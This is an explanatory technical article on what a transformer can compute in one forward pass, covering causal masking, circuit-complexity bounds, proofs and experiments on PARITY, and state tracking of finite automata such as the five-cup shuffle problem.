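# What a Transformer Can Compute in One Forward Pass, and What It Must Compute Beforehand

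## What a transformer computes in one forward pass

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one. Researchers at Google introduced the design in 2017, and essentially all large language models now use it. The network is a stack of layers. A model with 32 layers applies all 32 to every input, whether it is a request for a synonym or a mathematics olympiad problem. A forward pass is one run of the stack over all the text so far, and it produces one new symbol.

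Some problems seem to need many steps in a row, each using the result of the one before. To find the manager of Ann's manager's manager, one has to look up three names in order, and extra helpers can't do the third lookup until the second is done. A transformer can do a great deal of work in parallel, but only a limited number of steps in sequence in a single pass. Complexity theorists study this limit by proving which problems a network of fixed depth can solve. Other researchers train models on such problems or examine the inner workings of existing models. The two approaches often give conflicting results, and understanding why requires a fairly exact picture of what happens inside a pass.

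### From text to a grid

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) gives the standard formal description. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, often thousands of them) by adding an embedding, which depends on the token, to a positional encoding, which depends on the token's position in the sequence. Each position then has its own vector, and each layer updates all of the vectors. The numbers in these vectors are the model's activations.

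Attention, one of a layer's two parts, moves information between positions. Each position computes three new vectors from its current one: a query, a key and a value. The score between position *i* and position *j* is the dot product of *i*'s query and *j*'s key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in a key. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and position *i* receives the average of the values under those weights. If one score is much larger than the rest, position *i* gets nearly a copy of one position's value, so attention works as a lookup. If all the scores are equal, it gets a plain average, which can be used to count. A layer runs several of these attention heads at once and adds their outputs.

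The feed-forward block comes next. It processes each position's vector separately, multiplying it by a matrix, setting negative entries to zero and multiplying by a second matrix. The attention and feed-forward blocks each add their output to the vector they received, so a result from layer 4 is normally still there at layer 20 unless a layer in between cancels it.

Models that write text also have a causal mask, which lets each position use information only from itself and earlier positions. The mask sets the score for every later position to minus infinity, which gives that position a weight of zero. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

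We can draw this computation as a grid, with positions from left to right and layers from bottom to top. The embeddings form row 0. The cell at layer *l* and position *t* takes its input from row *l* − 1, at position *t* and every position to its left. Information can therefore move straight up or up and to the right, but not down or sideways within a row.

### When a later position can read a result

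The activation at layer *l* and position *t* depends only on lower layers at positions up to *t*. Suppose an intermediate feature, meaning a partial result that the activations represent, forms at layer 12 of an early token. Later tokens can read it from layer 13 upwards, but their first twelve layers run without it, even if the model computed it a thousand tokens ago. Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, described this early on as a drawback of the design, since the lower layers can't access higher-level results that already exist.

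The model can return a result to lower layers only by writing it out as a token, which re-enters at row 0 and is then available to every layer above. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026) point out in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* that one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000 bits, or about 17.

The table shows how the rule works in a toy model with three layers and a four-token prompt. It marks the cells that can affect the top cell at position 4, which produces the answer.

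| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | too late | too late | too late | produces the answer |
| Layer 2 | in time | in time | in time | in time |
| Layer 1 | in time | in time | in time | in time |
| Layer 0 (embeddings) | in time | in time | in time | in time |

The three cells marked "too late" are used in training to predict tokens 2, 3 and 4. They cannot affect the answer at position 4, because there is no layer 4 to take them as input.

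Now suppose the model must compute A, then B from A, then C from B to get the answer. It can compute A at position 2 in layer 1, B at position 3 in layer 2, and C at position 4 in layer 3, the last layer. If the model doesn't compute A until layer 2, it can't compute B before layer 3. Whether B is at position 3 or position 4, no layer is then left to compute C from it. But the model could output B as token 5. Position 5 would then have B as its input and need only one layer to compute C.

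Precomputation means forming a feature at an earlier position, or in an earlier layer, than the one that uses it. In the first version of the example, position 2 computed A before token 4 came in. This works only if tokens 1 and 2 contain the information A depends on. If a prompt lists facts and ends with a question, the causal mask prevents the positions before the question from using it. They can only compute features that might turn out to be useful. Any computation specific to the question has to fit into the columns from the question onwards.

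An experiment by Tirosh and colleagues suggests that the missing downward path matters in trained models. They trained two-layer transformers to combine a sequence of permutations of five objects, which is like following five cups through a series of shuffles. Even after eight times the usual training, the plain transformer could only handle sequences of up to 6 shuffles and was at chance from 12 on. They then trained a network of the same depth with a small extra part that passed the output at each position into the bottom of the network at the next position. It handled every length in the training range, up to 16. Other groups are building similar paths. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) describes a design in which the output of a sublayer at one position feeds the sublayers at the same depth and below at the next position. The rule no longer holds in models with such a path, but most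 of the theory is about the standard transformer, which doesn't have one.

### Longer prompts and written tokens

A longer prompt makes the grid wider but not taller. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens doubles the number of cells in each row and roughly quadruples the pairs of positions that each attention head compares, from about 500,000 to about 2 million. The added work in each row can be done in parallel because no cell depends on another cell in the same row.

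A longer prompt hardly changes the serial depth, the length of the longest chain of operations that must happen one after another. The depth does grow a little if we assume that a machine can add only two numbers at a time. Adding numbers in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on, takes 10 rounds for 1,024 numbers and 20 for about a million. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count this way and derive an upper bound that grows as *L*(log *T* + log *D*), for *L* layers, *T* tokens and vectors with *D* entries. For the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models, prompt length accounts for just 340 of at most 11,662 steps at full context. For a recurrent network, an older design that passes a state from each position to the next within a layer, the bound grows with *L* + *T*, so every extra token can add a step.

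A written token adds much more to what a transformer can compute than a prompt token does. It feeds a choice made at the last layer back into the first layer at a new position, so a chain of dependent steps can continue through all *L* layers again. Earlier positions don't change, because the mask stops them from reading the new token. A model that writes 500 tokens before it answers can make 500 extra passes through the layers, as long as the information it needs to carry from one pass to the next fits into the text. Tokens written before the answer in this way are called a chain of thought (CoT), and answering without them is called no-CoT.

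### Circuits as a measure of depth

Theorists prove results about serial depth by comparing transformers with Boolean circuits. A Boolean circuit passes *n* input bits through AND, OR and NOT gates, with no loops. Its size is the total number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so solving a problem for every length requires a family of circuits, one for each *n*. Theorists then study how size and depth grow with *n*.

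Two restrictions make the comparison meaningful. First, circuit size may grow only polynomially with input length *n* (as *n*² or *n*³, say, and not as 2ⁿ), since a circuit of exponential size could contain a table of all the answers. Second, some simple procedure has to generate the circuits. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023), in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, show that with a free choice of circuit for each input length, even tiny circuits can solve problems that no computer program can.

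Five classes of problem come up again and again.

| Class | What it allows | A problem inside it |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | constant depth, polynomial size, AND and OR gates with any number of inputs | adding two binary numbers |
| TC0 | the same, plus majority gates, which output 1 if most of their inputs are 1 | sorting, multiplication |
| NC1 | depth proportional to log *n*, polynomial size, at most two inputs per gate | working out whether a true/false formula is true |
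| L | a program whose working memory is proportional to log *n*, enough for a few counters | deciding whether a path joins two points in an undirected network |
| P | a program whose running time is polynomial in *n* | checking a string against any given context-free grammar |

Each class contains the one before it: AC0 ⊆ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ P. Mathematicians have proved that TC0 is larger than AC0, because AC0 circuits cannot compute majority. But Kolaitis and Sengupta note that it is still unknown even whether TC0 equals P. Most researchers believe that NC1 is larger than TC0, and much depends on this belief.

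A transformer with a fixed number of layers resembles a constant-depth circuit, and everything it computes in one pass lies in TC0, provided that its numbers have only on the order of log *n* bits. If NC1 is larger than TC0, no such transformer can solve the hardest problems in NC1 in one pass, including some that look easy. According to *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025), NC1 contains every regular language, meaning every pattern that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise, and nobody knows whether TC0 does too.

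### What a theorem implies for a finite model

Theorems of this kind are about inputs that grow without limit, whereas real models only process inputs of limited length. An impossibility result shows that, for any given number of layers, there is some length beyond which the network gets at least one input wrong, but it doesn't give that length. A model that is right 95% of the time doesn't contradict the result, which only rules out being right on every input.

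A fixed-depth transformer can solve some problems up to very large input lengths, even if it can't solve them at all lengths. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) studied two problems that no fixed-depth transformer can solve at all lengths, if the usual conjectures hold. They calculated that 32 layers suffice to recognise any regular language on strings of up to 107 symbols and to decide connectivity in networks of up to 128 points. With 80 layers, the figures rise to about 440,000 symbols and 2.1 billion points. The length a transformer can handle grows exponentially with depth, so at 80 layers it exceeds the length of most prompts. However, these results are for weights the two researchers designed on paper, and nobody measured them in a trained language model.

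Strobl and colleagues defend studying inputs of unlimited length on the grounds that fixing a maximum length makes every language finite and collapses the distinctions between classes. Testing at one small size has a related problem, because a big enough model can memorise the answers. Measuring how performance changes as *n* grows is more informative, since a model that still performs well has probably learned a method.

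### Expressible, learned, used

A function is expressible if some setting of the transformer's weights computes it. Training may never find that setting, even when a theorem proves that it exists.

Small transformers often fail to learn tasks that theory leaves open. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compared the predictions of seven theories with experiments on 19 tasks. They trained four-layer transformers on up to 65,536 examples of each task, at input sizes up to 256. They counted a task as learned if at least one of five training runs scored above 90% at the largest size, on a scale where guessing scores zero. The transformers learned eight of the 17 tasks that TC0 leaves open, and neither of the two that it rules out under the usual conjectures. Across the other theories too, predictions that a task is hard were more accurate than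 predictions that it is easy. This makes sense because a prediction of "easy" often rests on a construction by hand, or only on the absence of a proof that the task is impossible.

A transformer may fail at a task as a theory predicted, but for a different reason. Small transformers failed to check whether a given link appears in a list of links when they got feedback only on the final answer. They succeeded once Altabaa and colleagues gave them feedback on every link, so the architecture was capable of the task.

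Altabaa and colleagues also gave the tasks to five pretrained language models with reasoning switched off. The small transformers had learned to decide which of two symbols forms the majority at every size tested, while the large models failed at this as the lists grew. The results were reversed on the link-checking task. So even when a transformer can express a function and a tiny network can learn it, a far larger model may lack it if its training never required it.

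A model can give the right answer by memorising it or using a shortcut, so researchers have to examine its activations to learn how it reached the answer. Their two main tools are probes and activation patching. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as the intermediate answer to a two-step question, from the activations at one layer and position. If the probe works on new inputs, those activations contain the information, though the model may not use it. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two inputs, copy an activation from the first run into the same place in the second, and let the second run continue. If the output shifts towards the first run's answer, the copied activation helps to cause that answer.

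In 2024, Biran and colleagues used a variant of patching to study how models answer questions that chain two facts. A model would sometimes work out the first fact in a layer too high for the remaining layers to retrieve the second. They report that moving the late activation back into a lower layer corrected up to 66% of these failures.

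## Deciding whether a string has an even number of ones

PARITY is the problem of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. For 10110101, which has five, the answer is no. Theorists also use the name for the set of all strings with an even number of ones, and a network recognises PARITY if it correctly classifies every string as in or out of that set.

A machine with two states, "even" and "odd", solves the problem by reading the string from left to right. It starts in "even", switches state at each 1 and does nothing at each 0, and its final state is the answer. PARITY is therefore a regular language. Recurrent networks work in much the same way and learn PARITY easily. People apply the same rule to nested negations when they take "it is false that it is false that it rained" to mean that it rained.

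A transformer can't pass a state along a row of the grid, so in one forward pass it has to combine all the bits within a fixed number of layers. It can't leave out any of them, because flipping a single bit always changes the answer. Most of the proofs about transformers and PARITY start from this fact.

### Hard attention

Hahn (2020), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that a simplified transformer with hard attention cannot compute PARITY. Each head in this model copies the value at the position with the highest score (the earliest if there is a tie), whereas a real head takes a weighted average. Kolaitis and Sengupta call this unique hard attention to distinguish it from a variant that averages over tied positions.

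The proof sets some of the input bits to limit where the heads can attend. For a given head in the first layer, we can rank the positions by the highest score each could reach. If we then set a bit near the top of the ranking to the value that gives its position that score, the head will never attend to any position further down, whatever the bits there are.

Hahn used a probabilistic argument to show that setting a small share of the bits can limit every head in the first layer at once, so that each first-layer activation depends on a bounded number of the remaining bits. The first layer then acts as a more complicated embedding, and the same argument applies to the next layer. After the last layer, we have set perhaps 10% of the bits, and the output depends on at most *c* of the other 90%, where *c* doesn't grow with the string's length. In a long enough string, some free bit therefore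 has no effect on the output. Flipping that bit changes the right answer, so the transformer gets one of the two strings wrong. The same method works for nested brackets.

The proof assumes very little beyond hard attention and a fixed number of layers and heads. It allows weights of any size, numbers of unlimited precision, and feed-forward blocks that compute any function. But we can learn little from it about strings of realistic length, because its bound grows so quickly with each layer. A bound of *c* bits below a layer becomes *c*(2ᶜ*kH* + 1) bits above it, for *H* heads and a constant *k* that has to be large. Even with one head and *k* = 10, a bound of 1 bit becomes 21 bits after one layer and about 440 million after two.

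Hao, Angluin and Frank showed in 2022 that everything a transformer with hard attention computes lies in AC0, according to *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026). Circuit theorists had known since the 1980s that AC0 does not contain PARITY.

Angluin, Chiang and Yang proved in 2023 that hard-attention transformers with a mask recognise exactly the star-free languages. These are the regular languages built from single symbols with union, complement and concatenation, without the "star" operation that repeats a pattern any number of times. The set of strings that contain only ones is star-free because it is the complement of the set of strings that contain a 0. A single head can test for it by checking for a 0.

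For every star-free language, there is some number of repetitions of a block after which one more repetition never changes whether the string is in the language. Adding a 1 always changes whether a string is in PARITY, so PARITY is not star-free. The exact match between hard attention and the star-free languages holds only without positional encodings. With them, as Hahn points out, hard attention can also recognise the language of *a*'s followed by equally many *b*'s, which isn't even regular. It still cannot recognise PARITY, because the trapping argument allows any positional encoding.

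### Soft attention

The softmax in a real transformer gives every bit some weight, but it can't give every bit much. If all attention scores lie between −*A* and *A*, no position in a string of *n* symbols gets a weight above e²ᴬ/*n*. Hahn used this bound to show that flipping one bit changes the final activation at the last position, where the answer is read, by at most an amount proportional to 1/*n*.

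In the 10110101 example, a head that gives all eight bits equal weight outputs their average, 5/8 or 0.625. Flipping any bit changes the average to 0.5 or 0.75, and the feed-forward block must output "even" for both of those and "odd" for 0.625. A zigzag function with seven turns gives the right output for every 8-bit string, and a small block can compute it. With 800 bits, one flip changes the average by only 0.00125 and the zigzag needs 799 turns, but the block is still the same size.

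Hahn concluded that the network's confidence falls towards chance as strings grow. The formal result is about random strings that can end only after an even number of ones. In the limit of long strings, a transformer predicts the next symbol no better than a model that uses only how common each symbol is.

This result is weaker than the one for hard attention because it limits how confident a network can be, but not how accurate. A network that always gave the right answer a probability of 50.01% would be perfectly accurate. The result also assumes that the weights are the same at every input length, that the positional encodings stay below a fixed size, and that no step in the network can magnify a small difference without limit. The networks that do compute PARITY violate at least one of these assumptions.

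### Networks that compute PARITY

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, designed a two-layer transformer with soft attention that computes PARITY. The zigzag comes from the position numbers, which alternate between odd and even. If the string has *k* ones, the first layer computes *k*/*n* by averaging. Each position *i* has *i*/*n* in its encoding, so the network can find position *k* by matching the two values. The second layer uses that position to determine whether *k* is odd or even. For our string, 5/8 matches position 5, so the number of ones is odd.

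The difference between the two answers still shrinks as the string grows. Layer normalisation, a standard step that subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, can undo this. A small constant ε is added to the variance to prevent division by zero. If ε is zero, the step can enlarge an arbitrarily small difference enough to make the network both right and fully confident. Chiang and Cholak found that with ε above zero, the loss still grew with length towards 1, the value for guessing.

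Ordinary models use a positive ε, and their positional encodings don't depend on the length of the string, which isn't available at the early positions of a model with a causal mask. Later designs removed some of the departures from ordinary models but introduced others. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents one such design, and *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2025) presents another. The table follows the account in Kozachinskiy and colleagues, whose design is in the last row.

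| Design | Layers | Unusual requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Chiang and Cholak | 2 | an encoding that depends on the length of the string |
| Yang and colleagues | 2 | hard attention, and layer normalisation with ε = 0 |
| Kozachinskiy and Steifer | 3 | no causal mask, and encodings with no stated limit on their growth |
| Kozachinskiy and colleagues | 4 | encodings that grow as a power of the position |

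The four-layer network also looks up the position whose number equals the count of ones, but it relies almost entirely on softmax to select that position. It first splits the string into a fixed number of interleaved strings, each with few ones for its length. The next layer computes a number that depends on the count of ones in each string, and another layer multiplies this number by about *n*¹⁰, using encodings that contain *i*¹⁰. The last layer turns the result into attention scores, and the right position's score exceeds all others by order *n*⁶. Nearly all the weight therefore goes to that position, which supplies "even" or "odd", and the final feed-forward block combines the answers for the separate strings.

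Hahn's bound does not apply to this construction because the encodings, and so the scores, grow without limit. It is more realistic than its predecessors, since it uses soft attention, works with or without a mask and needs no layer normalisation. It would still be hard to run, because the scores can reach the order of *n*⁹ and detecting a gap of order *n*⁶ then requires arithmetic accurate to about one part in *n*³. For 1,000 bits that is one part in a billion, but single-precision numbers have only about seven significant digits.

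Kozachinskiy and colleagues also proved that one layer cannot compute PARITY with any fixed number of heads, even with unlimited precision. Their proof uses sensitivity, the number of single-bit flips that change the answer for a given string. PARITY has sensitivity *n* on every string of length *n*. Majority has an average sensitivity of about √*n*, because a flip changes the answer only when close to half the bits are ones.

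In a one-layer transformer, each head at the last position computes a fraction whose numerator and denominator are sums with one term per bit. The rest of the network is fixed, so its answer depends on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials of fixed degree in the bits. Kane proved in 2014 that, on average, only about √*n* single-bit flips change such a sign, apart from logarithmic factors. For 10,000 bits, that is on the order of 100 flips, whereas all 10,000 change PARITY. A transformer therefore needs at least two layers to compute PARITY, and the 2022 and 2025 designs use two.

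### Why training misses these solutions

People worked out the weights of all these networks by hand. When Chiang and Cholak trained transformers on PARITY from scratch, the networks failed to learn it, as others had found before. They also varied the one weight that computes *k*/*n* in their own solution. The loss rose and fell so quickly that even a small error in this weight would make it hard for training to recover the solution. Training changes weights in small steps that each reduce the loss, and here the slope of the loss gives almost no indication of which way the solution lies.

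Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that every transformer that computes PARITY has this problem if it uses layer normalisation and is wide enough for its depth. Suppose the output is +1 for "even" and −1 for "odd", and we add a tiny random change to all the weights. On long enough strings, the average squared change in the output is at least the average sensitivity divided by the string length, minus a term that shrinks exponentially with the network's width. For PARITY this bound is close to 1, the loss of a network that outputs 0 for every string. For majority it goes to zero as strings get longer.

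A very sensitive transformer needs either large weights or a layer normalisation step that divides by something close to zero. A small random change to the weights almost always moves the vector being normalised away from the point where its standard deviation is tiny, so the step no longer amplifies differences as much and the transformer loses most of its sensitivity. Theorists call such a solution a sharp minimum, where the loss is low at one point and high all around it.

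Hahn and Rofin tested this on two-layer transformers, each trained and tested on strings of a single length between 4 and 30 bits. They ran each task ten times per length and kept only the runs with a mean squared error of at most 0.001, which is close to perfect. So transformers can learn PARITY on short strings of fixed length, but the results don't show how often they do, because failed runs were excluded. Sharpness rose by about 0.05 per extra bit for PARITY, 28 times as fast as for majority, and came close to the theoretical limit of 1 at around 30 bits. In training runs at 25 bits, sharpness rose abruptly just as the loss fell to zero. They also tested the other tasks on longer strings, but found it infeasible to train comparably on PARITY.

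Sharpness also helps explain why, as several groups had observed, a network that has learned PARITY on short strings fails on longer ones. Training rarely reaches the exact minimum. The small remaining error may be harmless at 20 bits, but the theorem predicts that any deviation will cause failure on long enough strings.

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues studied how much of the space of possible weights computes a given function in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026). They counted the strings for which flipping any single bit leaves the function's output unchanged. Majority has many such strings, including any long string with 90% ones, while PARITY has none. They proved that a transformer with width *D*, *L* layers and random weights almost surely has at least *N*^((*D*−1)/(2*L*) − 5) such strings of length *N* once *N* is large enough.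 Random weights therefore have probability zero of computing PARITY on long strings. In their experiments, transformers trained on PARITY also failed to match its sensitivity to single flips.

The theorem is about very long strings, and it also rules out some easy problems, such as deciding whether the first bit is a 1. That problem has no insensitive strings either, yet transformers learn it reliably at moderate lengths. For a network with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the formula gives about *N*⁵⁹ strings. This exceeds the total number of strings of length *N* until *N* reaches roughly 535, so the guarantee can't take effect at shorter lengths.

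There are other gaps between these proofs and trained language models. Kövér and colleagues assume layer normalisation in every layer, so their result doesn't cover the four-layer network above. Hahn and Rofin study transformers without a causal mask and leave open whether adding one would change their result. Both proofs describe the weights around a solution or at the start of training, and neither follows how the weights change during training. Still, suitable weights do exist, and the proofs and experiments together make a good case that the obstacle is finding them.

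### Writing down the running parity

The task becomes much easier if the transformer can write intermediate results. Suppose it reads 10110101 and then writes one symbol for each bit, 0 if the number of ones up to that bit is even and 1 if it is odd. The table shows what it should write and what changes if we flip the fourth bit.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
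| Input bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Running parity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Running parity with bit 4 flipped | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last symbol is the answer, which is 1 for the original string and 0 after the flip. Each step depends on only two symbols, the parity just written and the next input bit. At step 4, for example, the transformer combines the 0 from step 3 with the input bit 1 and writes 1. Flipping bit 4 flips every symbol written from step 4 on, and the change doesn't shrink along the way because each symbol is either a 0 or a 1. In the averaging method, the same flip moved a single number by one eighth. Writing out the parities takes one forward pass for every bit.

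Hahn and Rofin proved that for parity, as for any finite-state machine, the sensitivity of each written step stays below a constant however long the string is, so their lower bound on sharpness no longer forces a sharp minimum. This removes the obstacle they had identified, but it doesn't prove that training will find the rule. When they trained a small two-layer transformer to write the running parity, sharpness stayed low even at around 300 bits, ten times the longest strings in the one-pass PARITY experiments. Earlier work had also found that transformers solve PARITY well with written steps.

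Sensitivity explains why PARITY is hard in one pass but easy with written steps. Circuit classes alone don't explain this difference. PARITY is in TC0 because majority gates can count, so the TC0 bound gives no reason to expect one pass to be hard. Each written step depends on only a few bits, and transformers learn such functions well. The step is mostly a lookup, in which the transformer has to pick out one input bit among *n*. Softmax dilutes that bit too if the attention scores are bounded, but scores that grow with log *n* are enough to prevent this.

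## Tracking the state of a finite automaton

The two-state machine for PARITY is a finite automaton. Other finite automata work the same way but can have any fixed number of states and more kinds of input symbol. Tracking the state means working out which state the machine is in after it has read any number of symbols.

Theorists usually study state tracking with a shuffling problem. Five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and each instruction in a list rearranges them, for example "swap the cups in places 2 and 4". The task is to work out where each cup ends up. Five cups can stand in 120 orders, so an automaton with 120 states can keep track of them. Mathematicians call the set of 120 rearrangements the group S₅, and working out the combined effect of a list of them is the S₅ word problem.

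Counting is enough for PARITY because the order of the bits makes no difference, but the final arrangement of the cups depends on the order of the swaps. If we start from ABCDE and swap the cups in places 1 and 2, then those in places 2 and 3, we get BCADE. The same two swaps in the opposite order give CABDE.

### Barrington's theorem

In 1986, David Barrington proved that the S₅ word problem is complete for NC1, meaning that it is in NC1 and that a very simple conversion turns any other NC1 problem into it. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) mentions simulating finite automata and evaluating true/false expressions as examples of problems that convert in this way. If TC0 contained the S₅ word problem, it would contain all of NC1.

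The proof uses shuffles to imitate logic gates. Suppose we do shuffle X, then shuffle Y, then undo X, then undo Y. If either shuffle leaves every cup in place, the other cancels with its reversal and the order stays the same. The order can change only if both shuffles move cups, so the four steps work like an AND gate, with "nothing moves" as 0.

To build a whole circuit, we have to use one gate's output as the next gate's input. This works with five cups because we can choose X and Y so that each moves all five cups in a cycle, and so does the result of the four steps. It fails with four cups or fewer, where nesting the trick deeply enough always leaves every cup in place. A NOT gate needs only an extra fixed shuffle. Each level of gates makes the list of shuffles at most four times as long, so a circuit of depth *d* becomes a list of at most 4ᵈ shuffles, each depending on one input bit.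 For a depth of log₂ *n*, that is at most *n*² shuffles, a polynomial number.

### Why a fixed number of layers stays in TC0

Merrill and Sabharwal proved the TC0 bound for fixed-depth transformers with softmax attention in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022). According to Strobl and colleagues, earlier work had covered only a simplified form of attention. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof assumes that every number in the network has on the order of log *n* bits. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that with a fixed number of bits, a head cannot spread its attention evenly over a long input, and the transformer computes only functions in AC0. Unlimited precision can make a transformer much more powerful, but no real machine has it.

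A small circuit can replace each part of a layer. Most operations in a layer, such as multiplying two entries or exponentiating a score, take a few numbers and produce one. If an operation's inputs have *c* log₂ *n* bits in total, where *n* is the number of tokens, they can take only *nᶜ* different values, so the circuit can contain a table of all the answers. With 1,024 tokens and 20 bits of input to the operation, the table has about a million rows. Looking up a row takes a constant number of gate levels.

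Attention also has to add up numbers from all *n* positions, and the circuit uses majority gates to do this. If we add some constant inputs to a majority gate, it can test whether at least *k* of its other inputs are 1. To add whole numbers, the circuit first uses a table to turn each number *v* into *v* wires that carry a 1. It then tests, for every *k* at once, whether at least *k* wires carry a 1, and the largest *k* that passes is the sum. The number of wires is polynomial because each number is at most *nᶜ*. The full proofs also deal with fractions and rounding.

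Each layer therefore becomes a circuit of constant depth. If one layer takes 20 levels of gates, 32 layers take 640, however long the input is. Chiang's proof in *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) covers both softmax attention and average-hard attention, in which a head divides its weight equally among the positions tied for the highest score. Merrill and Sabharwal see the bound as a consequence of the parallelism that makes transformers easy to train at scale, and they expect equally scalable architectures to have similar limits.

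Together with Barrington's theorem, the bound implies that no fixed-depth transformer with this precision can solve the S₅ word problem at every length, as long as TC0 and NC1 are different, which nobody has proved. This condition is easy to overlook. For example, *M²RNN* (2026) places tracking chess moves and evaluating programs "strictly outside" what transformers can express because these tasks are at least as hard as the S₅ word problem, but that follows only if TC0 and NC1 are different.

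### Combining steps in pairs

The obvious way to track 100 shuffles is to use 100 layers, one for each. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) looked for methods that need far fewer. They define a shortcut as a solution whose depth grows more slowly than the number of steps *T*, and they restrict their search to shortcuts whose width grows at most polynomially in *T*. The limit on width rules out brute force. With eight kinds of shuffle, a layer that used a table to do ten steps at once would need 8¹⁰ entries, or about a billion.

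Their general shortcut combines the shuffles before applying them to the cups. We can work out the joint effect of two consecutive shuffles without knowing the cups' starting order. The table does this for eight swaps. Each entry shows what a block of swaps does to a row that starts as ABCDE.

| | Swaps 1 and 2 | Swaps 3 and 4 | Swaps 5 and 6 | Swaps 7 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places swapped | 1↔2, 2↔3 | 3↔4, 4↔5 | 1↔2, 1↔5 | 2↔4, 3↔5 |
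| Round 1 | BCADE | ABDEC | EACDB | ADEBC |
| Round 2 | | BCDEA (swaps 1–4) | | EDBAC (swaps 5–8) |
| Round 3 | | | | AECBD (swaps 1–8) |

In round 3, EDBAC means that the new row takes its cups from places 5, 4, 2, 1 and 3 of the old one. The old row is BCDEA, so the result is AECBD, the same row we would get by doing the eight swaps one at a time.

Doubling the number of swaps adds one round, so *T* steps take about log₂ *T* rounds, or 7 for 100 steps and 10 for 1,000. In each round, each position in a transformer can use a head to fetch the result of the block just before its own. After *r* rounds, the position has the combined effect of the last 2ʳ swaps. Liu and colleagues proved that this method works for every finite automaton, with feed-forward blocks whose width grows as the square of the number of states. Their result doesn't conflict with the TC0 bound, because the number of layers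 grows with the length of the input.

### Automata that need only a fixed depth

A transformer can track some automata without needing more layers for longer inputs. With three cups, every shuffle is a rotation, which moves all the cups round by the same number of places, with or without one particular swap. Moving a rotation past a swap reverses the rotation's direction. A transformer can first work out whether an even or odd number of swaps came before each rotation, then add up the rotations, with a plus sign for even and a minus sign for odd. Both steps are counting, so the depth can stay fixed.

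Liu and colleagues used the Krohn–Rhodes theorem of 1965 to extend this to a large family of automata. The theorem breaks an automaton into simple parts, each of which can use the results of the parts before it. A fixed number of layers is enough if every part is either a counter that wraps around or a memory cell that the input can overwrite. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves that the layers for the separate parts add up, so a part that needs two layers and a part that needs three need five together. The general construction is practical only for small automata, since its width grows at least exponentially with the number of states.

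The group of rearrangements of four cups still breaks down in this way, but the group for five cups doesn't. By Barrington's theorem, a fixed-depth shortcut for five cups would mean that TC0 equals NC1. The same is true of the smaller group A₅, the 60 rearrangements of five cups that take an even number of swaps.

### What training finds

Liu and colleagues then trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 inputs. The networks had to give the state after every input, and their accuracy is an average over all 100 positions. The table shows the best of 20 runs except where noted.

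| Layers | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shuffles of five cups (S₅) | 7.9% | 19.7% | 51.8% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| The same, median run | 7.1% | 16.5% | 37.6% | 91.3% | 99.1% |
| All shuffles of four cups | 11.3% | 27.1% | 72.5% | 98.7% | 99.9% |
| Even shuffles of five cups (A₅) | 12.5% | 46.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Memorisation can't explain these results, because the networks saw at most a million of the 8¹⁰⁰ possible S₅ sequences. Averaging accuracy over positions makes the weaker networks look better than they are. A network that got the first seven positions right and guessed the rest would score 7.8%, about the same as the one-layer network.

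The table doesn't show the theoretical difference between four cups and five. Both tasks needed 13 layers to pass 99%, while A₅, one of the hard problems, needed only seven. Liu and colleagues warn that the comparison is not controlled, because the network gets more informative feedback on larger groups. Also, 100 steps take only seven rounds of pairing, which may well fit in 16 layers. A network can therefore do well on all three tasks without using a fixed-depth method for any of them.

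The networks also learned the running parity of a string, with 99.8% accuracy in the best two-layer run and 83.0% in the median one. They probably succeeded where other transformers had failed on PARITY because they got feedback after every bit, including the first few, where the parity is easy to work out.

The shortcuts were less accurate on data that differed from the training data. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on 40-bit strings with about as many ones as zeros, then tested them on strings with between 5% and 95% ones. Accuracy on parity fell as the share of ones moved away from half, and was lowest for counts of ones that were rare in training. This is consistent with a method that counts the ones and looks up whether the total is odd or even in a learned table, since training would leave the table wrong for rare counts. Accuracy also dropped sharply on strings longer than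 those in training. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, made no errors in either test, and neither did a transformer trained to write out the state after each step.

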